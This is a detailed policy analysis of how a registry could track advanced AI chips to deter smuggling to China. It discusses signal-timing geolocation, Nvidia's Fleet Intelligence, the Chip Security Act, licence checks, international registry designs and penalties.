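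4. The landmark notes the time again and checks the signature. If eight milliseconds have passed, the chip is at most 1,200 kilometres away.
5. Landmarks in other cities, such as Bangkok and Jakarta, do the same. Each result draws a circle on the map, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.
6. The registry compares that area with the address in the register and records the result.

Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the reply in step 4 rules out both Hainan and the mainland. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Grunewald, who supports the method and also uses a chip in Malaysia as his example. According to the article, developers have already demonstrated the method on H100s.

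Eight milliseconds is much longer than light needs to cross from Singapore to Johor and back. Cables follow indirect routes, light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, network equipment adds delays, and the chip takes time to sign. These delays can only make the chip seem farther away than it is, because no signal travels faster than light. A quick reply therefore shows that the chip's key is close by, but a slow one may only mean that the network was busy. The test locates the chip only if the key is still inside it, which is why Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by their fingerprints instead.

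### Precision and cost

In IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), Brass and Aarne compare signal timing with two more familiar ways of locating a device:

| Method | Typical precision | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning, such as GPS | 3 to 100 metres | Easy to falsify, unreliable indoors |
| Nearby transmitters, such as phone masts | 50 to 500 metres | Insecure, usually needs an extra antenna |
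| Signal timing | 10 to 1,000 kilometres | Imprecise, needs a network of landmarks |

Brass and Aarne prefer timing because it is harder to fake, although it is by far the least precise method. It is precise enough to tell Johor from China. Hanoi would be more difficult because it is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border. A landmark server in the city would need a reply within about one millisecond to rule China out, and ordinary network delays could easily take that long.

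AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* estimates that a software-only system for locating chips would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It says that fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide, and that Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update. Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer quoted in the article, doubts that the update would be much work. If 500 landmarks shared $1 million, each would get $2,000 for several years, which seems too little for a secure server. The estimate is more plausible for a few dozen landmarks near China, which would be enough to show that chips are not there.

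*Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), makes a larger comparison, covering physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. Only physical inspections and signal timing met all four criteria, which were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise explained the comparison in an interview with Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*.

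They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timing in any scenario. That is a strong result for timing, but all the scenarios come from one model, so they all omit any cost the model leaves out. Feldgoise acknowledges that timing has serious limitations and wants physical inspections to supplement it, especially for following up suspicious results.

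### Chips that do not reply

A chip can reply to a timing check only when it is switched on and connected, so the check reveals nothing about chips in a warehouse or on a ship until somebody installs them. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to go to mainland China.

Some working chips are offline because their owners keep sensitive machines off the internet. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says the sites holding these machines could have periodic audits instead.

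The registry therefore has to decide how to treat chips that do not respond. Suppose 2 per cent of the Johor cloud firm's 9,032 H100s, or 181 chips, do not respond in a given month. Some may be broken or behind a faulty network switch, and others may be missing. The registry could ask the firm for an explanation and then send someone to inspect a random sample. If a tenth of the unresponsive chips were missing, fewer than 30 checks would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. In a register of five million chips, however, 2 per cent is 100,000 chips, spread over many countries. The registry would have to prioritise chips that have been unresponsive for months and holders with unusually many unresponsive chips.

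Smugglers may divert chips before anyone installs them, so the registry should set a deadline for a chip's first reply, perhaps 60 days after the buyer confirms delivery. US officials have also secretly put tracking devices in chip shipments they considered at high risk of diversion to China, according to a Reuters report relayed by Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

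A sudden change in a chip's reply time may also mean that someone has moved the chip, but Brass and Aarne note that a change in the data centre's network connections could alter the reply time too.

A reply also does not show whether a chip's owner or user has changed. The B200s at Glomfjord would have replied from Norway before and after ByteDance's subsidiary rented them.

### Hoefer's objections

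In a 2025 article for Tech Policy Press, Hoefer calls real-time tracking of chips infeasible at scale. The chips are inside servers, often in data centres with several layers of owners and tenants. A GPU in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or could be part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Hoefer thinks that a chip's location means little without context, and that getting the context would take vast infrastructure, reliable international cooperation and intensive checks.

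Supporters have a good case that verifying chips' locations is feasible. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Nvidia itself has said that software-based location verification is technically feasible to develop. The proposals also require less than real-time tracking, since one reply a month, accurate to within a few hundred kilometres, would often be enough. Beverly and colleagues showed with tens of thousands of blocks of internet addresses that the measurement scales well. Investigating the chips that give odd replies or none would probably be much harder than sending the signals.

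Hoefer is right about context, and a registry would already have some of it because its entries name the holder and perhaps the tenant. It would depend on other countries for much of the rest. If the intermediary in Hoefer's example rented its chips from an honest cloud firm, the location would be correct and the problem would be in the customer's paperwork.

Critics also worry about security. The Action Fund replies that a timing check would extend features the chips already have and add no new weakness. Brass and Aarne add that nobody could use it to track chips without the owner's cooperation, because it only lets owners make claims that others can verify. These replies may satisfy a cloud company in Malaysia, but a government that already distrusts Nvidia's firmware would have little reason to accept more of it.

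The Foundation for American Innovation, another supporter, concedes that software checks are easier to deceive than tamper-proof hardware would be, but regards them as a cheap deterrent, particularly at large sites, where an owner would have to falsify the location of thousands of chips. Feldgoise expects the checks to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but says nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter.

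### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already does part of this. Nvidia describes it as a monitoring service for its data-centre chips. The operator installs a small program on each server, and the program sends data on the chips to an online service run by Nvidia. The operator can then see an inventory, temperatures, faults and idle machines. Nvidia released the software free for general use in May 2026, for three generations of chips starting with Hopper, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

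In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated a way to estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes the feature as an update that customers could choose to install. Nvidia maintains that its GPUs have no remote off switch or built-in tracker, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026).

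In early November 2026, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in South-East Asia would have to enrol in Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional, before they could become official Nvidia partners, a status that gives them preferred access to chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* notes that Nvidia had not said whether existing partners would have to enrol too. Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

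On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. They will have to use Fleet Intelligence to show BIS auditors the identity and location of their chips. The announcement came the day before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to meet three congressional committees, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery but has not disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that Nvidia gave no timetable and did not explain how it would verify locations during audits.

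Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* points out that the company did not say how many GPUs the requirement applies to, so nobody can work out what share of them the software covers. The companies that joined while enrollment was voluntary were probably not the ones BIS most needed to check.

A registry could still use the data to compare each neocloud's inventory with the register every night, and send inspectors only where the two differed. It should run its own landmarks, though, because Nvidia would otherwise be checking sales it profits from. Huang has said that Nvidia "counted every one" of Megaspeed's GPUs, which is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's report of tens of thousands that Nvidia did not see. If a public registry had its own count, officials would not have to choose between the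 two accounts.

### Electricity, satellite images and job records

A site's electricity use gives a rough check on how many chips it is running. The Johor firm's 9,032 H100s fill 1,129 servers, which draw up to 11.5 megawatts before cooling. An inspector should ask what else was there if the site used 25 megawatts, while a reading of three megawatts might mean that many of the chips were idle or missing.

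Power capacity also limits how many chips a site can run. In April 2026, Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia ended its contract and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another customer, according to Tom's Hardware. That much power could run at most about 54,000 H100s, even if none of it went to cooling, so a claim to be running 100,000 there would have been wrong.

Satellite images can help find undeclared sites. Ordinary images show new buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and infrared images show waste heat. An inspector could compare the locations of these sites with the addresses in the register. The images do not show whether a building contains chips, or which chips they are.

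*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates hardware-level methods by how ready they are. "Currently deployable" methods have working prototypes or products. "Near-term" methods need engineering but no basic research. Methods that require research and development are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" methods are ideas without a clear way to build them.

| Method | Rating | Main problem |
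|---|---|---|
| Cloud firms' billing and usage records | Currently deployable | Each firm's records cover only its own customers |
| Identifying AI training from patterns of use | Currently deployable with the cloud firm's cooperation, otherwise near-term | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate evasion |
| Checking customers' identities | Near-term | Cloud firms would have to coordinate |
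| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI | Other large computations look similar |
| Counting operations inside the chip | Requires research and development | No working prototype |

The cautious rating for power monitoring is justified. According to the paper, no published study has measured how often it would misclassify other work, such as climate simulation, as AI training. It can also miss AI training. Training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which is far below the one-megawatt threshold for a data-centre registry.

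Classifiers that look for patterns of use have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. Even at that accuracy, most flags can be wrong when large training runs are rare. If a cloud firm has 1,000 jobs, ten of them large training runs, and the classifier is wrong about 5 per cent of the training runs and 5 per cent of the other jobs, it would flag nine or ten of the training runs along with about 50 other jobs. The firm could check 60 jobs by hand, but a regulator could not treat a flag as proof.

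Counting operations inside the chip would give much better evidence of use. Leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the feature, according to an estimate the paper cites, and it would take another four years for enough chips to have it. Most of the chips now in data centres will probably be obsolete by then.

### Trade records and published models

A registry could subtract the number of chips it has registered from the number the makers shipped. If makers had shipped five million and the register had entries for 4.9 million, 100,000 would be unaccounted for, but the subtraction wouldn't show where they were.

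Customs records can help identify routes and companies worth investigating, but they capture only shipments whose paperwork names the chips. C4ADS used trade, procurement and corporate records to trace restricted Nvidia chips through South-East Asia to China. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that C4ADS found $13.4 million of these GPUs moving through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. One Hong Kong importer traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025. Some of the most valuable shipments had no recorded weight or insurance, and some had suspiciously round prices.

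Published AI models can also contain evidence of the hardware used to train them. Before training starts, software fills a model with pseudorandom numbers. Their arrangement depends partly on the design of the GPU, and traces of it can survive training. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (2026), Will DePue searched for these traces in models released by Chinese companies. Six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow companies to sell to China. Earlier models from the same companies matched the older Hopper generation.

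DePue reproduced 445 rows of one DeepSeek model's starting numbers exactly on a Blackwell B300, while an H100 gave different numbers. He also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time, according to Fakti's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets*. This is good evidence that the companies used Blackwell chips to create the starting numbers. DePue acknowledges that it does not prove they used the same chips for training. It also does not show where the chips were, and a Chinese company could have rented them abroad, as ByteDance did in Norway. An inspector could compare the result with rental records, but the result alone would not prove smuggling.

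### How many chips have been smuggled

Estimates of smuggling vary widely because they include chips that nobody has found. CNAS estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites a figure of about 140,000 for the same year, which would have been about 10 per cent of China's capacity for training AI models and 6 per cent of its capacity for running them. The higher estimates would raise those shares to 40 and 30 per cent.

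Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips for 2024 and 2025 together, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, the research group Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it. The estimates cover different periods and measure different things, so they do not show whether smuggling is growing.

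Court cases and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, but the number of chips in those schemes is only a minimum. Feldgoise compares the undetected smuggling to the hidden part of an iceberg, which could be 50 or 90 per cent of the whole. The true number of smuggled chips could therefore be twice the known number or ten times it. Random checks of a register would help to narrow this range because, unlike investigations that start from a tip, they do not depend on somebody having noticed something.

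In March 2026, US prosecutors described a company in South-East Asia that bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. They allege that about $510 million of equipment went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025, according to Exame. That would be nearly 13,000 chips if each chip and its share of the server cost $40,000. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested a man accused of sending China more than $300 million of servers with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore. Both cases rest on allegations, but in either one, a missed deadline for the chips' first reply could have alerted officials within months, without a tip.

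Penalties have been growing too. According to Fortune (2026), BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures for smuggling semiconductor technology to China in the year to May 2026. Applied Materials accounted for $252 million of that, for shipping chipmaking equipment rather than AI chips, so at most $168 million was for AI chips. A smuggler who moved $510 million of servers might regard a fine of that size as a business expense.

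## Giving the registry authority and getting holders to comply

When the reseller in Singapore could not account for 80 chips, the registry asked it for an explanation. If the reseller had ignored the request, a registry with no legal powers could have done little to compel an answer. Enforcement requires the power to demand records, enter warehouses and punish false reports. Governments have those powers, so a registry must either belong to one government or work through several.

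### What a national agency can reach

A national agency is the quickest kind of registry to set up because the government already has authority over companies on its territory. If Malaysia passed the necessary law, it could fine a Johor data centre for a false report and send inspectors the same week, but it could not make the reseller in Singapore show its records.

The United States has wider jurisdiction because its export controls still apply to American chips after they leave the country. A Malaysian company that resells an H100 to China can break US law without having an office in America. But BIS needs Malaysia's cooperation to inspect the company's building. If the company has no American assets, the main punishment is to cut off its supplies, which would do little to deter a company that buys from Huawei.

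A national registry should be fairly easy to fund. CNAS estimated that a full inspection programme would cost $10–12 million a year. If makers shipped five million accelerators a year, a fee of $2.40 on each would raise $12 million, and few buyers of a $40,000 chip would notice it. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so Congress might have to charge the fee on chips sold in the United States as well.

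### The record clause in the Chip Security Act

The US Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would give the United States an explicit legal basis for a chip register. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, mainly to make exporters verify the location of advanced chips. A short clause would also let the Commerce Department verify who owns an exported chip, keep a record of each chip's location and current end user, and require licence holders to supply this information.

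The clause was still there in June 2026, when Representative Bill Huizenga offered a longer version of the act as an amendment to the House defence bill. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) keeps the powers over ownership and records almost word for word, but changes much of what surrounds them:

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
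| What exported chips need | Location verification | Any approved way to detect illegal diversion, including audits |
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | One year |
| Record of locations and end users | Commerce may keep one | Commerce may keep one |
| Who must supply information | Holders of export licences or other authorisations | Anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, overseeing, distributing or exporting the chips |
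| Changing how smuggled chips work | Commerce must study methods | No such study, and no duty to require a kill switch |
| Penalties | No separate clause | The same as for other export-control violations |
| Waiver | None | Commerce may waive any requirement under certain conditions |

The wider duty to supply information would make the record much more useful, because servers can pass through freight companies and warehouses that never apply for an export licence. In the Singapore example, the freight company had the delivery note for the missing chips, and Commerce could have demanded it under the June text.

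The record could still lack detail, and because the amendment says "may", Commerce could choose never to start one. The amendment also counts a computer as a "product", so a server with eight H100s might get a single entry, which wouldn't show whether its owner had swapped the chips inside. The amendment doesn't define "end-user" either. At Glomfjord that could mean Nscale, which runs the machines, or ByteDance's subsidiary, which rents them. To track individual chips and tenants, Commerce would need to settle both points in its regulations.

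Chips in the United States would be exempt. That makes sense for catching smugglers, but a treaty would require a record of how much computing power American companies have, which a register without those chips could not provide.

Commerce would also have a lot of say over how strict the rules are. According to Rehman, the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 required mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable". The June amendment requires them only as far as they are consistent with Commerce's recommendations, which are due 210 days after the act becomes law. Annual paperwork might therefore be enough if Commerce recommended it. Rehman thinks the deadlines are far too long, but points out that Commerce could act sooner.

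The waiver has stricter conditions. Commerce would have to find that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security. It would also have to show that its existing powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips outside the rules, and give Congress 30 days' notice with supporting figures.

### Where the bill stood in December 2026

By November 2026 the Senate's version of the defence bill included the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. The Trump administration had discussed the chip measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last congressional leader to approve including the act in the final bill. People familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that the act had changed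 little.

As of 4 December, the negotiators had not released the final text and Congress had not passed it. The record clause is likely still in the text, given the "minimal changes", but this is unconfirmed. Eastland's summary mentions location tracking and inventory monitoring, but not a government record.

The act will probably become law, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but individual measures can still be dropped near the end. The Gain AI Act would have given American buyers priority for AI chips, but Nvidia and the White House succeeded in getting it removed from the 2025 bill.

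### The industry's objection and Foster's account

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former particle physicist who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia privately told him something quite different.

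In November Foster told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technical details of chip tracking with Nvidia's representatives, they replied, "yeah, of course we can do this". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays the interview and adds that, according to Foster, the representatives never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

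Former congressional staff, however, told Semafor that in 2025 Nvidia said locating its chips would take entirely new technology, which smugglers could easily fool. This account comes from Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), which draws on reports by Semafor and other outlets. Nvidia may have told the two groups different things, or the groups may have been discussing different standards. Estimating which country a chip is in is much easier than building a check that a determined smuggler cannot fool.

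Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection alone would be weak evidence. But Nvidia has since made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds so that they can show BIS auditors where their chips are. The company would now find it hard to argue that the basic task of locating chips is impossible.

The objection is even weaker against the record clause. Companies have long kept inventories of expensive equipment. The June amendment would accept audits and signed declarations instead of electronic checks, and it would not make companies change their hardware to verify a chip's location. The association's best remaining argument is probably cost, especially for companies with small numbers of chips at many sites.

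Nvidia has also questioned whether the problem is large enough to justify the effort. In October 2026 it said the diversion uncovered by authorities and journalists was insignificant compared with the capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). That may be true of proven cases, but nobody knows how many other cases remain undiscovered.

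A national registry would have to withstand pressure from the companies it depends on for data. Semafor reported that in January 2026 officials were drafting conditions for exports of H200s to China, including vetting anyone who bought more than a few thousand chips. Nvidia pushed to raise that threshold to tens of thousands, according to Freedom Bunker. BIS replied that agencies routinely work with companies on licence conditions. A legislature could reduce the pressure by writing the reporting threshold into the law, though the threshold would then take longer to change.

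### A licence that the chip checks

The Chip Security Act would help officials find a smuggled chip but would not stop it from running. In 2025 Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill that would both track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. He now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect.

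A licence check could work like this:

1. The registry signs a licence containing the chip's register number, its holder and an expiry date.
2. The holder loads the licence onto the chip.
3. Each time the chip starts, its security processor checks the signature, the number and the date.
4. If they are all correct, the chip runs normally. If not, it refuses to start or runs very slowly.
5. Before the licence expires, the holder confirms the chip's details and location, and the registry issues a new one.

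The chip could not rely on the server's clock to check the date, because an owner could set the clock back. The chip would need its own secure clock, or a licence that expired after a certain amount of computation, as O'Gara and colleagues discuss.

A licence would make registration as necessary for a chip as it is for an internet address. A smuggled chip would stop working when its licence ran out, even if no inspector found it. Buyers would pay less for chips that might soon stop working, so smuggling would become less profitable.

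Nvidia objects to any built-in means of disabling its products. In August 2025 it argued that there is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, according to the Taipei Times (2025), and its chief security officer wrote that kill switches would be a gift to hackers. A licence check need not be secret, since Nvidia could publish how it works, and it would not need a remote command to turn chips off. But an attacker who shut down the registry could stop licence renewals, and one who stole its signing key could issue licences for smuggled chips.

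Shorter licences would stop smuggled chips sooner but make registry failures much more dangerous. If smugglers took chips at random times, a smuggled chip would keep running for about six months on average under a yearly licence, and for three or four days under a weekly one. If holders renewed at the last moment, a three-day breakdown at the registry would stop about 43 per cent of chips on weekly licences but less than 1 per cent of those on yearly ones.

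Foreign buyers worry instead that Washington could refuse to renew their licences during a trade dispute. A hospital or defence ministry might buy Huawei chips to avoid that risk, even if they were slower. Letting the host country issue the licences would reassure such buyers, but a government that tolerated smuggling could then license smuggled chips.

Licences would not affect chips already in use unless the makers could add a licence check through firmware that owners could not avoid. The idea is promising enough to test on new chips going to high-risk destinations, with yearly licences and a generous grace period. Requiring it for every accelerator would be reckless until engineers had tried hard to break it.

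### An international registry

National registers work poorly when a chip crosses a border. If Singapore records that 80 chips left for Malaysia and Malaysia has no record of them arriving, neither government will notice the discrepancy unless it sees the other's entries.

A single international registry could receive every report directly, roughly as Sastry and colleagues' common ledger would. It would hold each chip's full history and could spot the missing 80 chips as soon as the deadline for confirming delivery passed. But it would have no police or courts of its own, and every government would have to trust one organisation with its companies' secrets.

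*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests the IAEA and Intelsat as models for such an organisation. The IAEA checks what states do with their own nuclear material, whereas Intelsat began as an organisation through which governments jointly owned communications satellites. A registry modelled on the IAEA would own no chips and would keep records and carry out inspections, while one modelled on Intelsat might own a shared cluster and rent out time on it.

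The IAEA also shows how national registers can feed into an international one. When one state reports an export of nuclear material, the agency looks for a matching import in another state's report. A chip registry could do the same every week by comparing identifiers:

| Arrangement | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One national agency | Existing courts, inspectors and budget | Little power abroad |
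| One international registry | A complete history of each chip in one place | No powers of enforcement |
| National registers that report to an international body | Each government enforces its own rules, and mismatches show up | A government can file false reports |

National registers that report to an international body look like the best arrangement. Malaysia could keep its own data-centre law, and the international body would need only the information that crosses borders. False reports from a government are a serious risk, but a single international registry would have much the same problem, since its staff could not enter a country without permission.

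A useful agreement would need few members at first. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins mapped the public cloud in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024) and found that many countries host no AI computing. Others mainly have chips suited to running finished models, and only the rest have chips suited to training new ones. The study did not cover private clusters, so some countries that appear to have no AI computing may have some.

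A few governments could therefore cover most advanced chips, provided they included those of the countries where companies design, make and run the chips. Taiwan is an awkward case because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but is not a member of the United Nations. The IAEA inspects nuclear material there under special agreements, and a chip registry could probably operate under similar ones.

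China would be harder to bring into the registry, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that the United States and its allies begin without it. Their registry could track most Nvidia chips, at least until they were smuggled into China, but it would not be enough for a treaty limiting AI development because it would omit Huawei's chips and China's private clusters. China would also be less likely to join later if the first members had designed the registry mainly to enforce export controls against it.

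Members could check shipments more closely when they are going to countries that keep poor records. Export licences might take two weeks for a country whose reports matched those of its neighbours, and three months for one with many unexplained gaps. This would give governments a reason to fund their registries properly. But a poor country might have gaps because it lacks staff, so the international body should offer training before it recommends delays.

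### Who may read the register

A register becomes more useful but also more dangerous as more people can read it. The most cautious option is to let each government see only the records of chips on its own territory, which it could usually demand from companies anyway. Even this would help governments such as Malaysia's, which asked Washington for a list of chip importers, but it would not help Singapore trace servers that had already left the country.

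Sharing entries among all member states would fix that problem, but each government would learn how much computing power the others' companies have, and a spy would need to break into only one government's systems to steal every entry. The international body could reduce the risk by matching reports itself and showing each government only the entries that involve it.

Researchers could apply for access to particular data, as they do for confidential census records. Outsiders sometimes find things that officials miss or are slow to act on. According to Freedom Bunker, Bloomberg found in Malaysian trade records that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 processors in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales and shipments to the company. The chips may have come through other companies, but investigators could use the record to ask about a specific shipment.

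Publishing the whole register would let anyone look for such discrepancies. There is precedent for publishing sensitive information, since internet registries publish who holds each block of addresses and the IAEA publishes the locations of nuclear power reactors. Large data centres are hard to hide anyway. But a complete chip register would reveal much more than a data centre's location. Competitors could see when a company was preparing to train a larger model, and thieves or saboteurs could learn which building held the newest chips.

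Full publication therefore goes too far, and access should depend on the kind of information:

| Information | Who could see it |
|---|---|
| Total capacity in each country | Everyone |
| Whether a particular chip is missing or stolen | Anyone who enters its register number |
| Holder, site and number of chips | The host government, with other governments seeing entries that involve them |
| Tenants and beneficial owners | The host government's investigators, and others on request |
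| Fingerprint seeds and test results | A few registry staff |

Even a country total could reveal a company's exact holdings if, for example, that company owned every accelerator in Luxembourg. Statistical agencies often withhold a figure when too few companies contribute to it, and the registry could combine the totals for small countries for the same reason.

The lookup for missing chips would be cheap and very useful. A company buying second-hand H100s could check their serial numbers before paying, without learning who had owned them. The registry should limit how many numbers one person can check in a day, because otherwise someone could try millions and work out which ones were in use.

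### A deposit for keeping the entry current

The registry also needs ordinary owners to remember to report, and a refundable deposit would give them a reason to do so. The maker would pay 5 per cent of a chip's price when it registered the chip, and would presumably add this to the buyer's bill. On a $40,000 chip, the deposit would be $2,000. Each year for five years, the registry would pay $400 to whoever was then the registered holder, as long as the chip passed a check.

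For the Johor cloud firm with 9,032 H100s, the deposits would total about $18.1 million and the yearly refund $3.6 million, which the firm would be unlikely to forget to claim. The 80 chips missing from the reseller's stock would leave $32,000 in refunds unclaimed at the end of the first year, which would alert the registry even if it had overlooked the original delivery problem.

The deposit would also encourage buyers of used chips to report the sale, which they currently gain nothing by doing. If a chip is sold after two refunds, $1,200 of the deposit remains, but the new owner can collect it only once the register lists them as the owner.

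The delay would cost honest owners some money. If a company could otherwise earn 8 per cent a year on its money, five yearly payments of $400, which total $2,000, are worth about $1,600 on the day it buys the chip. The scheme therefore costs it about $400 a chip, or 1 per cent of the price. A start-up short of cash might find this harder to absorb than Google would.

With five million new chips a year at that price, the registry would collect $10 billion annually and, after five years, hold about $30 billion at any one time. Interest of 4 per cent would bring in $1.2 billion a year, about 100 times the cost of CNAS's inspection programme. The registry should return most of the interest to owners, and an independent trustee should hold the money so that a government could not spend it.

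A deposit would not stop serious smuggling. Someone who can sell a $40,000 chip in China for $50,000 would still profit after losing $2,000, and the amount at stake falls each year. A smuggler might also try to collect the refunds by having the chip complete its yearly check from abroad. The registry should therefore require evidence of location as well as a signature, and visit a random sample of claimants.

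The scheme would be easier to start than a treaty because only the few countries where chip designers are based would need to require it. Chips already sold would have no deposit, so the registry could use some of the interest on other chips' deposits to pay their owners a small reward for registering, perhaps $100 a chip. This would not persuade owners whose chips were imported illegally.

### Punishing late, false and missing reports

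Penalties should be lighter for late reports than for false ones. A university that forgets to report two broken chips needs a reminder. A cloud firm that misses every deadline for a year should pay a fine large enough to make it hire someone to handle its reporting. Prosecution is appropriate for people who knowingly invent a buyer or report working chips as destroyed.

The US Export Control Reform Act already allows severe punishment. Civil fines can reach twice the value of a transaction, and wilful violators can go to prison for up to 20 years. The case that prosecutors described in March 2026 involved $510 million of equipment, so the maximum civil fine would be over $1 billion. The June amendment would apply the same law to violations of the Chip Security Act, so a company that refused to supply information for the record could also face these penalties.

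A fine is hard to collect from a shell company with no money. The registry would get better results by refusing new chips to the shell's beneficial owners and related companies, and by making sellers liable if they ignored obvious warnings. For instance, a reseller that shipped ten servers to a company with no registry account should have to pay for the missing chips itself.

Makers should also face penalties, because so much of the register would depend on their reports. According to Freedom Bunker, Bloomberg has reported that the sales to Megaspeed that Nvidia disclosed to the US government were about 50,000 chips short. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as sales through server builders that Nvidia did not count as its own. With a register, officials could check the identifiers Nvidia filed against those that Megaspeed and its suppliers had confirmed, and ask about each missing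 chip.

When the register opens, owners of existing chips should have about six months to enter them without a late penalty, because many will have lost invoices or bought from resellers that no longer exist. An amnesty for smuggling itself would bring in more chips, but it would also reward people who broke the rules and encourage others to wait for the next amnesty. One compromise is to offer it only to owners who did not know the chips were smuggled and can identify the seller.
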